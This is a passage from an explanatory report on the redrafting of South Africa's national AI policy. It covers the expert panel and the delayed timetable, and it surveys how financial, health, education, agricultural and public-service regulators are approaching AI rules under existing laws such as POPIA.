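The word "radical" in the headline makes sense in light of the April draft as many readers understood it. Digital Policy Alert's *Department of Communications and Digital Technologies closes consultation* (2026), an entry in a database of digital regulation, summarised the draft's approach to governance as a list of new institutions. To someone who knew the draft from such summaries, a plan to issue guidelines and leave the rest to sectors would look like a reversal.

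The shift could also be a reversal in practice. If the redraft contains neither the Regulatory Authority nor the Ombudsperson, a bank that uses AI to decide on loans would answer only to its existing regulators. The DCDT would lose influence too if its main task were to write guidelines, because it would have less reason to coordinate regulators or step into disputes between sectors.

The case for a change of emphasis rests on the draft's text, most of which could be kept without the new bodies. Brand told Currency that the draft's sectoral approach was deliberately chosen over a broad law like the EU's, and thought South Africa could make either work.

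The April draft was also less centralised than some proposals elsewhere in Africa. A bill proposed in Nigeria would require licences, audits and annual impact assessments for high-risk systems, according to TechCabal. South Africa's draft included licensing only as an option, so moving to voluntary guidelines was a less radical change than it would be from the Nigerian model.

On the public evidence, the shift is better described as a change of emphasis than as a radical change. The sector strategies had been one part of the April plan, and the government made them the main part. The change would be radical if the redraft left out the Regulatory Authority, because that was the body closest to a single central AI regulator. Leaving out the Monitoring Centre or turning the Commission into a small office would matter much less.

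### What the plan leaves undefined

The first uncertainty is which sectors have to act. The April draft gave several lists that did not match, and the July plan refers only to "individual sectors". Some uses of AI also belong to no particular sector. Employers in mining, retail and banking can all buy the same software for screening job applicants, and it is unclear whether each industry would write its own rules or the labour department would write one set for all.

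Even in an obvious sector such as health, several bodies could claim the task of writing the strategy. The national Department of Health makes policy, provincial departments run the public hospitals, one statutory body registers doctors and another regulates medical devices. Any of them could write a strategy for its own part of the system. The government has not said who would choose between them or approve the result.

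It is also unclear whether a sector must write a strategy. Cabinet can direct national departments to write one, but it has much less control over independent regulators and professional councils, whose duties come from their own Acts. Parliament could make strategies compulsory by law. MPs were considering a dedicated AI Act in November, Whitehead reported, although Sondlo had ruled out legislation a year earlier. If strategies are not compulsory, a sector would face no penalty for failing to write one, and the sectors with the least money and expertise would be the most likely not to.

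It is just as unclear whether the guidelines will be a minimum that every sector must meet or suggestions that a sector can reject. With a minimum, patients and borrowers could both expect, for example, to be told when an AI system had helped make a decision about them. If the guidelines were only suggestions, borrowers might have that protection and patients might not.

The deadline for sector strategies remains an open question. Under the April schedule, sectors were supposed to adopt them by the end of March 2027. The redraft is now due to reach Cabinet by March 2027, with public comment still to follow, so sectors that wait for the final guidelines will miss the deadline. A sector could start earlier, using the 2024 framework and existing law, but it might then have to revise its strategy when the national guidelines appear.

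## Who is rewriting the policy, and by when

Officials in the DCDT are redrafting the policy with advice from seven outside experts. Minister Solly Malatsi decides how much of the advice to accept and then takes the text to Cabinet. The department first planned to submit it by November 2026 but now aims for March 2027. The public will see the redraft only after Cabinet has approved it for comment.

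### The seven advisers

Malatsi announced the expert panel in his budget speech in May, less than a month after he withdrew the April draft over its invented references. ITWeb reported that the panel would "drive the development" of the policy, which overstates its role. The members are:

- Benjamin Rosman, the chair, is a professor of computer science at the University of the Witwatersrand, where he heads the MIND Institute for AI research and runs a robotics laboratory.
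- Vukosi Marivate is a computer scientist at the University of Pretoria and directs its African Institute for Data Science and Artificial Intelligence.
- Alison Gillwald studies digital policy at the think tank Research ICT Africa and is an adjunct professor at the University of Cape Town.
- Heather Irvine is a competition lawyer and co-heads the technology sector at the law firm Bowmans.
- Tshepo Feela is a commissioner at the National Planning Commission, which advises the government on long-term development.
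- Jabu Mtsweni heads the cyber and information security centre at the Council for Scientific and Industrial Research.
- Lufuno Tshikalange is an advocate who specialises in data privacy and cyber law.

Rosman said in MyBroadband's *Dream team to fix AI policy blunder in South Africa* (2026) that Malatsi personally chose and contacted each member. The panel covers AI research, law, governance and security well, but none of the seven joined as a specialist in healthcare, schooling, farming or banking. This gap has mattered more since July, when the government's plan to let sectors write their own strategies became public. Malatsi had picked the panel two months earlier and may not have had that plan in mind.

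Some members also have ties to the AI industry. According to MyBroadband, Marivate co-founded Lelapa AI, a South African AI company in which Rosman has also been involved, and Google gave Rosman's institute R17.5 million in research grants in 2025. A panel without such ties would probably have lacked much of the expertise the department needed. The ties are still a good reason to publish the panel's advice so that readers can judge it.

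### What the panel can and cannot do

Jeanette Morwane, an acting deputy director-general in the DCDT, explained the division of work to Parliament's communications committee on 26 May. The panel makes recommendations to the minister, and a team in the department then rewrites the document. Mzekandaba lists five tasks in the panel's terms of reference:

1. Assess whether the positions in the withdrawn draft are sound, whether the evidence for them is adequate, and whether they fit international practice and a "framing document" from the department.
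2. Identify the sections that the department should revise, expand or remove, and explain why.
3. Recommend real, published sources to replace the invented ones and strengthen the evidence.
4. Answer specific questions from the minister in writing.
5. Review the new draft and a draft discussion document once the department has written them, and give a final opinion on whether they accurately reflect the panel's recommendations and whether serious concerns remain.

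The first two tasks show that the department meant to repair the April draft rather than start again. Malatsi justified this to MPs by saying that much of the draft's substance "had not been widely contested" before News24 exposed the references. That is weak evidence of support, because the public had little more than two weeks to respond and several law firms found serious problems with the proposed institutions.

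The framing document further limits the panel by setting out the government's priorities, the constitutional and legal principles, and the policy direction for the review. The department therefore chose the general direction before the panel started work. It is unclear whether the July plan came from the panel's advice or from the department.

The risk in the third task is that the department could keep a proposal and then look for a source to support it. The new reference list would be accurate, but the evidence would not have shaped the policy. The first task offers some protection, since the panel can say that a proposal lacks adequate evidence.

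The fifth task lets the panel see the finished text and tell the minister if the department has ignored its advice. But none of the five tasks includes publishing that opinion. The minister could take the draft to Cabinet even if the panel still had serious concerns, and the public might never learn of them.

"We have been told that we are not writing the policy," Rosman told MyBroadband in June. The terms of reference do not oblige the government to follow everything the panel recommends. He did not yet know how much influence the advice would have, and said the panel could not see all the political constraints. He planned to focus on core principles, partly to settle disagreements among the members and partly to keep the advice from becoming outdated as the technology changed.

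Giving the minister the final decision is reasonable because he, unlike the panel, answers to Parliament for the policy. The arrangement would be easier to trust if he also had to give public reasons for rejecting a recommendation.

### MPs' objections to the panel

Before the May hearing, Parliament said the committee wanted to hear how the department would develop a "credible and consultative" AI policy framework. ITWeb reported that MPs complained the department's presentation was too brief and dealt with remedies instead of explaining what had gone wrong.

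They also asked how Malatsi had chosen the panel, what it would cost and why he preferred six people to a colloquium with a wider range of participants. The six apparently do not include Rosman, the chair.

Malatsi said the members work without pay and the department covers only expenses such as transport and venues. He said he had looked for a balance of academia, governance, technology and cybersecurity when choosing them, and described them as globally recognised. That explains the mix of skills but not why he chose these seven over others with similar skills.

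He defended the panel's size by calling it "a manageable team". A small group can review a long document and agree on written advice within a few months, which would be difficult for a large colloquium. But a colloquium could have included the hospitals, banks, schools and regulators that will have to apply the policy. Malatsi told MPs that the department would still consult outside groups, so the consultation could still be broad, depending on whether those groups can comment on actual proposals or only on general aims.

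In its 2 June response, the national science academy, ASSAf (2026), treated the withdrawal as an opportunity and called for greater transparency, scientific rigour and expert oversight. The panel provides expert oversight, but the department has done much less to make the process transparent.

### How the timetable slipped

In February, before the withdrawal, the department expected to publish the first draft in March and finalise the policy in the 2026/27 financial year, according to Baker McKenzie. The department announced a new timetable in May, and van Rooyen reported another in October. The October entry in the final column follows from the other dates, because comment and revision still have to come after Cabinet's first approval.

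| Timetable | Draft goes to Cabinet | Public comment | Final policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | By March 2026 | From March 2026 | During 2026/27 |
| May 2026 | By November 2026 | From January 2027 | By the end of March 2027 |
| October 2026 | By March 2027 | After Cabinet approves the draft | After March 2027 |

The May timetable was always tight. If the department had published the redraft on 1 January and allowed 60 days for comment, as it did in April, comments would have closed on 2 March. Officials would then have had about four weeks to study the comments, revise the text and get it through Cabinet again. The department had taken far longer than that to turn its 2024 framework into a full draft. If it had published the redraft at the end of January, the comment period would have run into April, past the deadline for the final policy.

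The deadline has remained 31 March 2027, the end of the financial year, but what Malatsi promises to deliver by then has changed. In May, he aimed to "finalise and deliver a credible AI policy outcome" by that date, The Citizen reported. By September, he committed only to putting a draft before Cabinet by then, according to Schutters. If Cabinet approves the draft at the end of March and again allows 60 days for public comment, comments will close at the end of May at the earliest. Officials would still have to revise the text before Cabinet could adopt it.

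These stages are easy to confuse. MyBroadband's June article gave January 2027 as the date the policy was due, but that was the target date for public comment.

#### The 30 November deadline

In late October the drafting team was working towards an internal deadline of 30 November, probably for completing the text. That would leave other departments up to four months to examine it before it went to Cabinet. The department was still reviewing and redrafting the policy in mid-November, when Malatsi joined President Cyril Ramaphosa's delegation to Silicon Valley, according to Patel (2026), in *After AI policy setback, Malatsi takes SA's AI ambitions to Silicon Valley*.

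As of 6 December, nobody had publicly confirmed that the team met the deadline. Meeting it would not have produced a public document, so the lack of news does not mean the team was late.

The cause of the wider delay is also unclear. Malatsi warned MPs in May that the timetable had "various dependencies", such as Cabinet's procedures and the rules on public comment. But he already knew about those when he set the November target, so they do not explain why the target moved by four months.

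The late start may be part of the explanation. The panel had not met by 26 May, which left less than six months for it to review the old draft, officials to write a new one and the panel to check it. The July change of direction could also have added work, because a plan centred on sector strategies would affect much of what the April draft said about institutions and enforcement.

Malatsi told MPs that the department had to move quickly to avoid a long "policy vacuum". South Africa is absent from the World Bank's list of economies with an AI strategy because it has not adopted a policy, but this does not mean that AI is unregulated in the country.

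### The part other state bodies play

The redraft needs more than the DCDT's approval. It will presumably have to pass the same impact assessment and clusters as the April draft before it reaches Cabinet. These stages give other departments a chance to object, but no one caught the invented references at any of them the first time.

When Khumbudzo Ntshavheni announced in June that Cabinet had approved the withdrawal, she said the rework should ensure that the policy "establishes national standards on the ethical use of AI", according to SAnews. The plan to rely on sectors became public a month later. National standards could be stricter than the guidelines in that plan if every sector had to meet them, but there might be little difference if they were voluntary.

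Two panel members, Feela and Mtsweni, come from state bodies, the National Planning Commission and the Council for Scientific and Industrial Research. They serve as individual experts, so their advice does not commit either body to the rewritten policy.

The State Security Agency, South Africa's civilian intelligence service, may also be involved. iAfrica tagged Whitehead's October report on the redraft "State Security Agency", but the tag doesn't show whether the agency is helping to write the text, checking it for security risks or doing something else.

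The April draft also covered cybersecurity and the pooling of security data. If an intelligence service commented on those proposals, the public would have good reason to ask what it recommended.

### The November meeting with Parliament

Officials working on the redraft appeared before the communications committee again in November and told MPs they had no mandate to brief them on it, according to TechCentral's *Officials leave MPs in the dark on South Africa's AI policy* (2026). At the same meeting, the committee considered a proposal for a dedicated AI Act. TechCentral published the article on 24 November, six days before the internal deadline.

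This was a step back from May, when Malatsi led the delegation himself and the department presented the panel's tasks and a timetable. The officials may have had little choice, because civil servants speak for their minister and would normally need permission to discuss a text that Cabinet has not approved.

As a Cabinet member, Malatsi has a wider duty under section 92 of the Constitution to give Parliament full and regular reports on matters under his control. Section 56 lets a committee summon people and require institutions to report to it. Neither section clearly entitles MPs to every unfinished draft. But the department could have told them, without releasing any of the redraft, whether the panel had delivered its recommendations, which other bodies were involved and whether the text would be ready on 30 November.

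### What is lost while the text is closed

The department is following the government's usual order, in which Cabinet approves a draft before the minister publishes it. Malatsi took this order for granted when he explained the timetable in May, referring to "the actual natural processes of engaging with Cabinet". There is a sensible case for it, since ministers share responsibility for national policy and can disagree more freely before a text is public. Publishing first might also lead a company to spend money preparing for a proposal that Cabinet later rejects.

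The disadvantage is that outside readers find mistakes only after Cabinet has endorsed the text, as happened with the invented references. The panel makes a repeat less likely, especially if it checks the sources in the finished draft as well as recommending new ones. But its seven volunteers cannot replace the hundreds of specialists who might read a published text.

Substantive mistakes are harder to correct at that stage than bad references. Once several departments have agreed on a text, removing a new regulator or changing a definition can mean reopening negotiations. The public can still influence the policy, but by the time it comments, officials will have more reason to defend what they have written.

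The closed process is a particular problem for a sector-led policy because a medical council or financial regulator cannot plan its own strategy properly without knowing what the national guidelines will require. If the department consults these bodies privately, the larger and better-connected ones are likely to learn more than the rest.

The department could publish more without changing the order of approval. The panel's terms of reference provide for a discussion document, like the one the department released in 2024. If the department published the new document early, or a summary of the panel's recommendations, sectors could start preparing while Cabinet considers the policy.

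## How individual sectors write their own AI rules

Several South African regulators started work on AI long before the July 2026 plan. The financial regulators surveyed their industry in 2024 and had a discussion paper out for comment by the start of December 2026. The medical device regulator and the council that registers doctors both issued documents on AI in 2025. Schools, universities and farming appear to have no national AI strategy of their own, and the public service is only starting to write common rules. None of these bodies has produced the kind of sector strategy the April draft described.

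### Financial services

South Africa splits financial regulation between two main authorities, an arrangement known as Twin Peaks. The Prudential Authority, which operates within the South African Reserve Bank, checks that banks and insurers are financially sound, while the Financial Sector Conduct Authority (FSCA) oversees how they treat customers. The Reserve Bank protects the stability of the financial system as a whole and oversees payments. The National Credit Regulator oversees lending by enforcing the National Credit Act of 2005.

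The FSCA and the Prudential Authority get most of their powers from the Financial Sector Regulation Act of 2017. They can issue standards, separately or jointly, that financial institutions must follow. They can also inspect a company, order it to correct a breach and fine it. They can use their existing powers to regulate a bank's use of AI without a new AI Act or the DCDT's permission.

One set of binding rules already covers a form of AI, automated financial advice, often called robo-advice. Since 2017, companies that provide it have had to employ competent people to oversee the system, monitor and test its algorithms, and maintain proper controls. *Artificial Intelligence in the South African Financial Sector* (Hlophe and Mabetha, 2025), the two authorities' joint research report, cites these rules as an example of how the sector regulates automated decisions. But the rules concern advice,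 so they do not apply when a bank uses a model to refuse someone a loan.

The Prudential Authority has also introduced standards on cyber security, cloud computing and the storage of data abroad, according to *Banks face stricter AI scrutiny as regulator sharpens focus* (Malinga, 2026). A bank that runs an AI system on a foreign cloud service has to take these into account. But the standards cover the security of systems and data, so a bank could meet them with a model whose decisions nobody can explain.

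#### The 2024 survey

The FSCA and the Prudential Authority ran a voluntary survey from October to December 2024 on how financial companies were using AI. About 2,100 institutions replied, and 220 (10.6%) used AI. Hlophe and Mabetha divided the replies into six groups.

| Group | Who it includes | Replies | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks | South African and international banks | 21 | 52% |
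| Payments | Payment providers, system operators and fintech companies | 54 | 50% |
| Pensions | Pension funds | 22 | 14% |
| Investments | Asset managers, fund managers and hedge funds | 1,107 | 11% |
| Insurance | Insurers and insurance brokers | 744 | 8% |
| Lending | Non-bank lenders and credit brokers | 102 | 8% |

The figure for banks is less reliable than it looks because it represents 11 of the 21 banks that responded. South Africa has 67 banks, so more than two-thirds are missing, and banks that already used AI may have been more willing to respond. The pension figure is even less reliable because it is based on 22 replies in a sector with more than 5,000 funds.

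The 8% figure for insurance is weak evidence about the large insurers that set prices and decide claims. The country has only 158 registered insurers, so most of the 744 replies must have come from brokers, many of them probably small businesses.

Six banks expected to invest over R20 million in AI during 2024, according to the charts in the FSCA and Prudential Authority's report. They made up more than half of the 11 banks already using AI, but fewer than a third of the banks that replied. The accompanying press release, *Financial Sector Conduct Authority and Prudential Authority release report on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), describes them as more than half of bank respondents.

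The survey also asked the 220 AI users whether they had any method for explaining what their models did. Hlophe and Mabetha write that 21% had none, but their chart shows 34%. The higher figure fits their other charts better, which show that 29% of the 59 insurance firms and 40% of the 120 investment firms used no method. Those two groups alone account for about 65 companies, or 30% of all the AI users. Only one of the 11 banks had no method.

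Mawson (2026) reports in *Financial sector AI sprints ahead of rules* that fewer than three in ten of the institutions using AI had board-level oversight of it and a process for validating models. Nine in ten named data privacy as an ethical priority, but only 48% had ethical guidelines and about one in five had an ethics officer or an AI governance committee.

#### From the survey to a discussion paper

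The Financial Sector Conduct Authority (FSCA) and the Prudential Authority published their report on AI in November 2025. They promised to follow it with a discussion paper and to align their work with any national approach the government developed. The law firm ENS advised clients in *FSCA And Prudential Authority Publish Landmark Report On AI* (2025) that the report was not legally binding but indicated how the authorities would supervise AI.

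In a speech on 8 May 2026 (Tshazibana, 2026, *Regulation and supervision of the financial sector*), Fundi Tshazibana, who heads the Prudential Authority, said she expected the discussion paper early in the second half of the year. She said it would "set out a regulatory approach" and that, after consultation, the authorities would announce regulatory arrangements, "probably by early next year".

The discussion paper came later than that, partly because the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors risks to the global financial system, was preparing its own list of sound practices for AI. The FSCA was holding off on rules until the board reported and planned to draw on its principles for the paper, as Whitehead (2026) explained in *FSCA Holds Off on AI Rules Until Global Standards Body Reports*.

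The FSCA, the Prudential Authority and the Reserve Bank had published a paper on the use of AI in the financial sector by 2 December 2026, with comments due towards the end of February 2027. They ask whether companies should classify AI systems as high, medium or low risk, who inside a company should be accountable for those systems, and how companies should manage risks from models and outside suppliers. According to van Rooyen (2026), in *Regulators want answers on use of AI in financial sector*, they also ask whether companies rely too heavily on a few AI providers.

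The paper is more tentative than Tshazibana had suggested in May. Mawson quotes the FSCA as saying that it "does not prescribe regulatory requirements, propose policy positions, or set supervisory expectations". Comments are open until late February, so binding rules by early 2027 are very unlikely. The authorities could issue non-binding guidance sooner.

The FSCA linked the paper to the DCDT's National AI Policy Framework of August 2024, which had called for this kind of work in individual sectors. The financial regulators therefore had a national text to refer to while the redraft was closed to the public. The April draft left the definition of "high-risk" largely to sectors, and the discussion paper is a first attempt to define it for finance. If the national guidelines define the term for every sector, the financial regulators' categories could differ from the national ones and may have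 to change.

The FSCA is also developing a separate "AI framework". Malinga (2026), in *FSCA builds AI guardrails as digital regulation expands*, describes it as part of a programme to make the regulator itself more automated and data-driven. The framework appears to mainly cover the FSCA's own use of AI, and should not be mistaken for rules on banks or insurers.

#### How explainability could become a duty on a bank

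Explainability means being able to give the reasons for an AI system's output. A bank that uses a simple scoring formula can do this easily by listing the points each applicant gained or lost. When a model combines hundreds of variables, even the people who built it may be unable to follow how it reached a particular result.

The authorities' report recommends two techniques for such models, SHAP and LIME. SHAP takes the difference between an individual result and the model's average prediction and divides it among the inputs. If a model gives the average applicant an 8% chance of defaulting on a loan and one applicant a 20% chance, SHAP might attribute seven of the 12 extra percentage points to missed payments, four to a short employment history and one to everything else. LIME builds a simpler model that imitates the complex one for cases close to the applicant's.

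Both techniques describe how the model behaved, but they do not show that the applicant really missed the payments or that it was fair to count a short employment history against them.

Section 62 of the National Credit Act already requires a lender that refuses credit to give the dominant reason in writing, but only if the applicant asks. This applies whether a person or a model made the decision. In the example above, the bank could name the missed payments and would not have to disclose anything else about the model. POPIA separately restricts some fully automated decisions.

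A broader duty would probably develop in these stages:

1. The authorities state a principle. They did this in November 2025, when they encouraged institutions to use recognised techniques such as SHAP and LIME. A bank that ignored this advice broke no rule.
2. They consult on what the principle should require. The discussion paper belongs to this stage.
3. They publish a draft standard. Under the Financial Sector Regulation Act, they must explain the need for it and its expected effects, and allow at least six weeks for comment.
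4. They submit the standard to Parliament and then issue it. From the date it takes effect, each bank has a legal duty.
5. Supervisors check compliance. They could ask a bank for the reasons behind a sample of refused loans, order it to fix a model it cannot explain, or fine it.

The authorities could also stop after the consultation and issue only guidance. To turn the principle that "AI should be explainable" into a rule, they would have to specify which decisions it covers, what the customer is entitled to know and what records the bank must keep for its supervisors. Without those details, a bank could claim that almost any arrangement complies.

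The FSCA has hinted that it might not always need a new standard. In its *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board, it argued that poor explainability in important decisions about consumers is more than a technical difficulty and "can be a regulatory breach". It did not name the rule that a bank would be breaking. It may have meant financial companies' general duties to treat customers fairly, but a bank could dispute that reading, so a specific standard would be much easier to enforce.

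The Prudential Authority put more emphasis on what supervisors need to know. Its *Response to Consultation* asked firms to be ready to explain their models and AI-driven decisions to regulators as well as customers. It also recommended that important models be independently validated and that credit decisions involve human reviewers with the authority and expertise to challenge the system. Tshazibana was less confident about human review, wondering aloud whether the humans would catch problems or were "just sitting there to keep regulators happy".

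Hlophe and Mabetha note a trade-off between a model's performance and how easily people can explain it, so a strict duty to explain decisions might require a bank to give up some accuracy. This could affect people with no formal credit history. The FSCA sees potential in models that judge such applicants on other data, such as mobile phone use or utility payments, but these models can be harder to explain than a conventional credit score. It also warns that incomplete data could lead the same models to exclude these applicants again. That risk is a reason to require explanations, since applicants who do not know why they were refused have little chance of showing that the decision was wrong.

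The duty could be stricter for riskier uses. Tshazibana proposed separating low-risk uses, such as summarising meetings, from high-risk ones, such as pricing credit. A bank would then need detailed explanations for loans but not for meeting summaries.

The FSCA points out that institutions in developing economies depend heavily on outside suppliers for AI models and often cannot see how those models work. If a supplier refuses to explain its model, a bank has no explanation to pass on. The Prudential Authority therefore wants contracts with AI providers to include audit rights, and Tshazibana was clear that the licensed institution remains responsible. Holding banks responsible would put pressure on software companies that the financial regulators do not supervise, although a small lender has far less bargaining power with a global supplier than a large bank has.

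#### Flexible rules and limited staff

The two authorities differ slightly on flexible rules. The Prudential Authority welcomed the Financial Stability Board's reliance on principles instead of detailed requirements, and judged this approach flexible enough for new kinds of AI. But it said the document's largest gap was the failure to explain how smaller firms should apply the principles.

The FSCA accepted the flexibility but warned that where regulators are short of staff, a framework without firm requirements "can effectively become voluntary in practice", because companies follow only the easiest parts. It asked for a short list of minimum requirements, with no exemption for small companies.

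The request comes from one of the country's better-funded regulators. The FSCA had revenue of R1.235 billion in the year to March 2026, Malinga reports, which is nearly half the DCDT's budget for 2026/27. But it oversees thousands of companies and describes its team as small for that task. Tshazibana likewise named a shortage of AI skills among supervisors and in the industry, and she worried about companies sending her staff unchecked AI-generated material. If the FSCA doubts that it could make flexible principles work, regulators with less money will find the guidelines in the July plan even harder to apply.

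The financial regulators can share expertise through the Intergovernmental Fintech Working Group, which they set up in 2016. Its members include the National Credit Regulator, the Competition Commission, the tax authority and the National Treasury. The group has run sandboxes for new financial products, and Tshazibana said in May that it was developing a programme of work on AI. It can help its members agree on an approach, but each member must use its own powers to make a rule.

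### Health

The health sector has finalised more AI documents than the finance sector, but it has fewer mechanisms for checking the technology itself. Authority is divided between the South African Health Products Regulatory Authority (SAHPRA), which regulates medicines and medical devices, and the Health Professions Council of South Africa (HPCSA), which registers doctors and many other practitioners.

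#### Software as a medical device

Software that helps to diagnose or treat patients can count as a medical device, which brings it under SAHPRA. The regulator set out its position in *Regulatory Requirements of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Medical Devices*, which is dated 19 August 2025 and reached the industry in September. SAHPRA drew on comments from the British and Australian device regulators and from an international working group on AI in devices. It also received feedback from Apple and the healthcare company Roche, which both have a commercial interest in the rules.

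The title refers to "regulatory requirements", but SAHPRA classes the document as a communication to industry, which tells companies how the regulator understands the law. The duties come from the Medicines and Related Substances Act and its regulations, and SAHPRA would have to rely on those to take action against a company.

The main weakness is that SAHPRA had still not started to register medical devices by October 2025, as Financial Mail's *Medical devices aren't regulated in South Africa* (2025) reported that month. Registration is the stage at which a regulator examines a product and decides whether companies may sell it. Parliament gave SAHPRA a mandate over all devices through amendments that took effect in 2017; before then, the state regulated only devices that emit radiation or electromagnetic energy. Kirsten de Klerk told the magazine that many people wrongly assume that any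 device on sale has been tested and approved.

SAHPRA licenses the companies that make, import and distribute devices, so it has some control over suppliers. It has also set out what it expects of AI devices, but the registration process that would test them does not yet operate, so SAHPRA can hardly use it to hold back an unreliable diagnostic program. In this respect it is in a weaker position than the FSCA, which already has working procedures for supervising companies and lacks only a rule on AI.

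#### Doctors and other practitioners

The HPCSA regulates the people who use the software. It published draft guidelines on AI for public comment in early 2025 and had issued the final version, Booklet 20, by November. The council says in its *Updated Ethical Guidelines* that the booklet sets out its ethical expectations for the use of AI in healthcare. Bowmans advised that the council expects all registered medical practitioners to know the booklet's contents.

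Although Booklet 20 is a guideline, practitioners who ignore it risk being disciplined. The HPCSA, which works under the Health Professions Act of 1974, uses its ethical guidelines as a standard when it judges a practitioner's conduct. After a disciplinary inquiry, it can fine practitioners, suspend them or remove them from the register, which ends their right to practise. The council has authority only over individual practitioners, so software companies and hospital groups do not face these penalties.

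The HPCSA usually acts after a complaint. Patients who do not know that AI was used in their diagnosis are unlikely to complain about it, so the guidelines will have the most effect if doctors follow them without supervision.

Doctors may face practical pressure in the opposite direction. In Hitzeroth (2026), *AI*, a medicolegal consultant at the Medical Protection Society describes a public health system short of staff and money, where AI could improve access to care and save time. Those are good reasons to use it, but the clinicians with the heaviest workloads, who stand to gain the most from relying on AI, also have the least time to check its results.

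For software that reads chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis, SAHPRA has authority over the product and the company that sells it, the HPCSA has authority over the doctor who acts on the result, and a provincial department or private hospital group decides whether to buy it. If the software is not registered, it may reach the ward without any regulator having examined it. Much of the responsibility then falls on the doctor, who can question a single reading but cannot test the software on thousands of patients.

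#### The health department

The Department of Health does not appear to have published an AI strategy or AI rules for hospitals. Public hospitals therefore lack national guidance on which systems to buy, how to test them on South African patients and who should monitor them afterwards. SAHPRA and the HPCSA cannot fill that gap because neither manages hospitals.

The department would be the natural body to write a sector strategy that brings the existing documents together. It could accept SAHPRA's requirements for products and the HPCSA's expectations of practitioners, and concentrate on purchasing, training and monitoring.

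### Education

Two national departments share responsibility for education. The Department of Basic Education sets policy and the curriculum for schools, while nine provincial departments run the public schools and employ most of the teachers. The Department of Higher Education and Training oversees universities and colleges. Neither national department appears to have published an AI strategy or binding AI rules for its part of the system.

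Schools would benefit first from common AI rules for assessment. Matric is the school-leaving qualification that universities use for admission, and in most subjects about a quarter of the final mark comes from work done during the year. Pupils can now produce much of that work with a chatbot. If one school forbids this and another allows it, their marks no longer measure the same thing, yet universities compare them directly. The Department of Basic Education could set a national rule with Umalusi, the statutory body responsible for the quality of school qualifications.

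Teachers have a professional body much like the HPCSA. The South African Council for Educators registers them, maintains a code of ethics and can remove a teacher from its register. It could add guidance on AI without waiting for a national policy. But education has no counterpart to SAHPRA, so a school that buys a tutoring program or automated marking software has no regulator to ask whether it works.

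The Higher Education Act of 1997 leaves each university to govern itself, and several have written their own rules or guidance on AI in teaching and research. These can bind students and staff through the university's disciplinary code, which makes them more enforceable than guidelines from the national department would be. They also vary, so a use of AI that one university permits may be misconduct at another.

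Some variation is sensible, since a computer science course and a literature course have different reasons to allow or restrict AI. A national strategy would be more useful on matters that individual universities handle poorly, such as giving students access to AI tools they cannot afford. The Council on Higher Education, which accredits university programmes, could also ask each institution to show that it has a workable policy, without prescribing the content.

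### Agriculture and public administration

The national Department of Agriculture makes farming policy, and the provinces provide much of the advice and support that farmers receive. No AI strategy or AI rules for agriculture appear to be public. Some older laws apply to particular machines and products, whatever software they use. A farmer who sprays crops from a drone, for example, has to follow aviation rules and use a registered pesticide.

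Farmers use AI to spot crop disease, forecast yields and plan irrigation. Bad advice will mostly cost them money rather than deny someone else a loan or a diagnosis, so a shortage of rules is probably not agriculture's main problem. The loss can still be severe for a small farmer, but a strategy would help small farmers most by providing affordable internet access, reliable local data and advice in a language they speak. These require a budget, which the department can seek without new regulatory powers.

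In public administration, the government regulates itself. Under the Public Service Act of 1994, the minister for public service and administration sets norms for information management and electronic government, and can issue directives that national and provincial departments must follow. No such directive on AI appears to be public.

The most concrete rules are the DCDT's internal ones on disclosing and checking AI use. The department's staff must follow them as a condition of their work, but they do not apply in other departments. The DCDT is also preparing guidance with the National School of Government that could spread the same approach, though other institutions would be free to ignore it.

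A directive would close that gap fairly quickly, including at Home Affairs, which had its own case of invented references. But rules about drafting documents would cover only part of the risk. A department that used AI to select grant applications for investigation would also need rules on testing the system, telling applicants about it and correcting its mistakes. The DCDT's internal rules, as its leaders described them to Parliament, do not cover these.

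### The sectors compared

The sectors' readiness to write AI rules does not match the government's priorities. Finance has done the most preparation, although the April draft did not list it as a critical sector. Financial regulators had an advantage because they had broad powers to set standards and regular contact with the companies they supervise, and because international bodies were already working on the subject. Education and agriculture have no single regulator with comparable powers over the companies that supply their AI systems.

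The financial regulators have described staff shortages without giving numbers, and the other bodies do not appear to have published how many of their staff work on AI. The last column of the table therefore mainly compares legal powers.

| Sector | Main authorities | AI rules and documents | Binding force | Powers and staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | FSCA, Prudential Authority, Reserve Bank, National Credit Regulator | Rules on automated advice (2017), research report (2025), discussion paper (2026) | Only the rules on automated advice bind companies | Can set standards, inspect and fine; short of AI skills |
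| Health | SAHPRA, HPCSA, national and provincial health departments | SAHPRA communication and HPCSA Booklet 20 (both 2025); no departmental strategy found | SAHPRA relies on existing law; the HPCSA can discipline practitioners | SAHPRA licenses companies but had not begun registering devices by October 2025 |
| Schools | Department of Basic Education, provinces, Umalusi, Council for Educators | No national AI rules found | None | Can set policy, assessment rules and professional standards |
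| Universities | Each university, Department of Higher Education and Training, Council on Higher Education | Individual universities' rules; no national strategy found | University rules can bind students and staff | Universities can discipline; the Council accredits programmes |
| Agriculture | National and provincial agriculture departments | None found | None specific to AI | Can fund and advise farmers; older laws cover drones and pesticides |
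| Public administration | Minister for public service and administration, individual departments | DCDT's internal rules; wider guidance in preparation | Bind DCDT officials only | The minister can issue directives to national and provincial departments |

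## The laws that already apply to AI in every sector

South Africa's general laws already bind the people who develop and use AI. The Protection of Personal Information Act (POPIA) matters most because it restricts some fully automated decisions about people. Laws on equality, administrative action, employment and consumer protection cover other kinds of harm.

Existing laws apply to AI in South Africa even without a national AI policy. Pansy Tlakula, who chairs the Information Regulator, said in September that the lack of a national policy makes AI "a free for all", according to *InfoReg unpacks regulatory complexities posed by AI* (Mzekandaba, 2026). That is true of internal AI policies, which many companies do not have, but not of the law. Enforcement is weaker, as the Regulator does not appear to have penalised anyone for breaking POPIA's rule on automated decisions, and no court appears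 to have interpreted the rule in 2025 or 2026.

### Who has duties under POPIA

Most duties in South Africa's *Protection of Personal Information Act, 2013* fall on the "responsible party", the organisation that decides why and how to process personal information. A supplier that processes the information on that organisation's behalf is an "operator". If a retailer buys software to screen job applicants, the retailer is the responsible party and the software company is usually an operator. If the software company also uses the applications to train its own products, it probably becomes a responsible party too, because it is processing them for its own purpose.

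The Act covers foreign companies that process information with equipment in South Africa. It does not cover information that nobody can link to a person or an organisation, so a system that predicts pump failures from sensor readings falls outside it.

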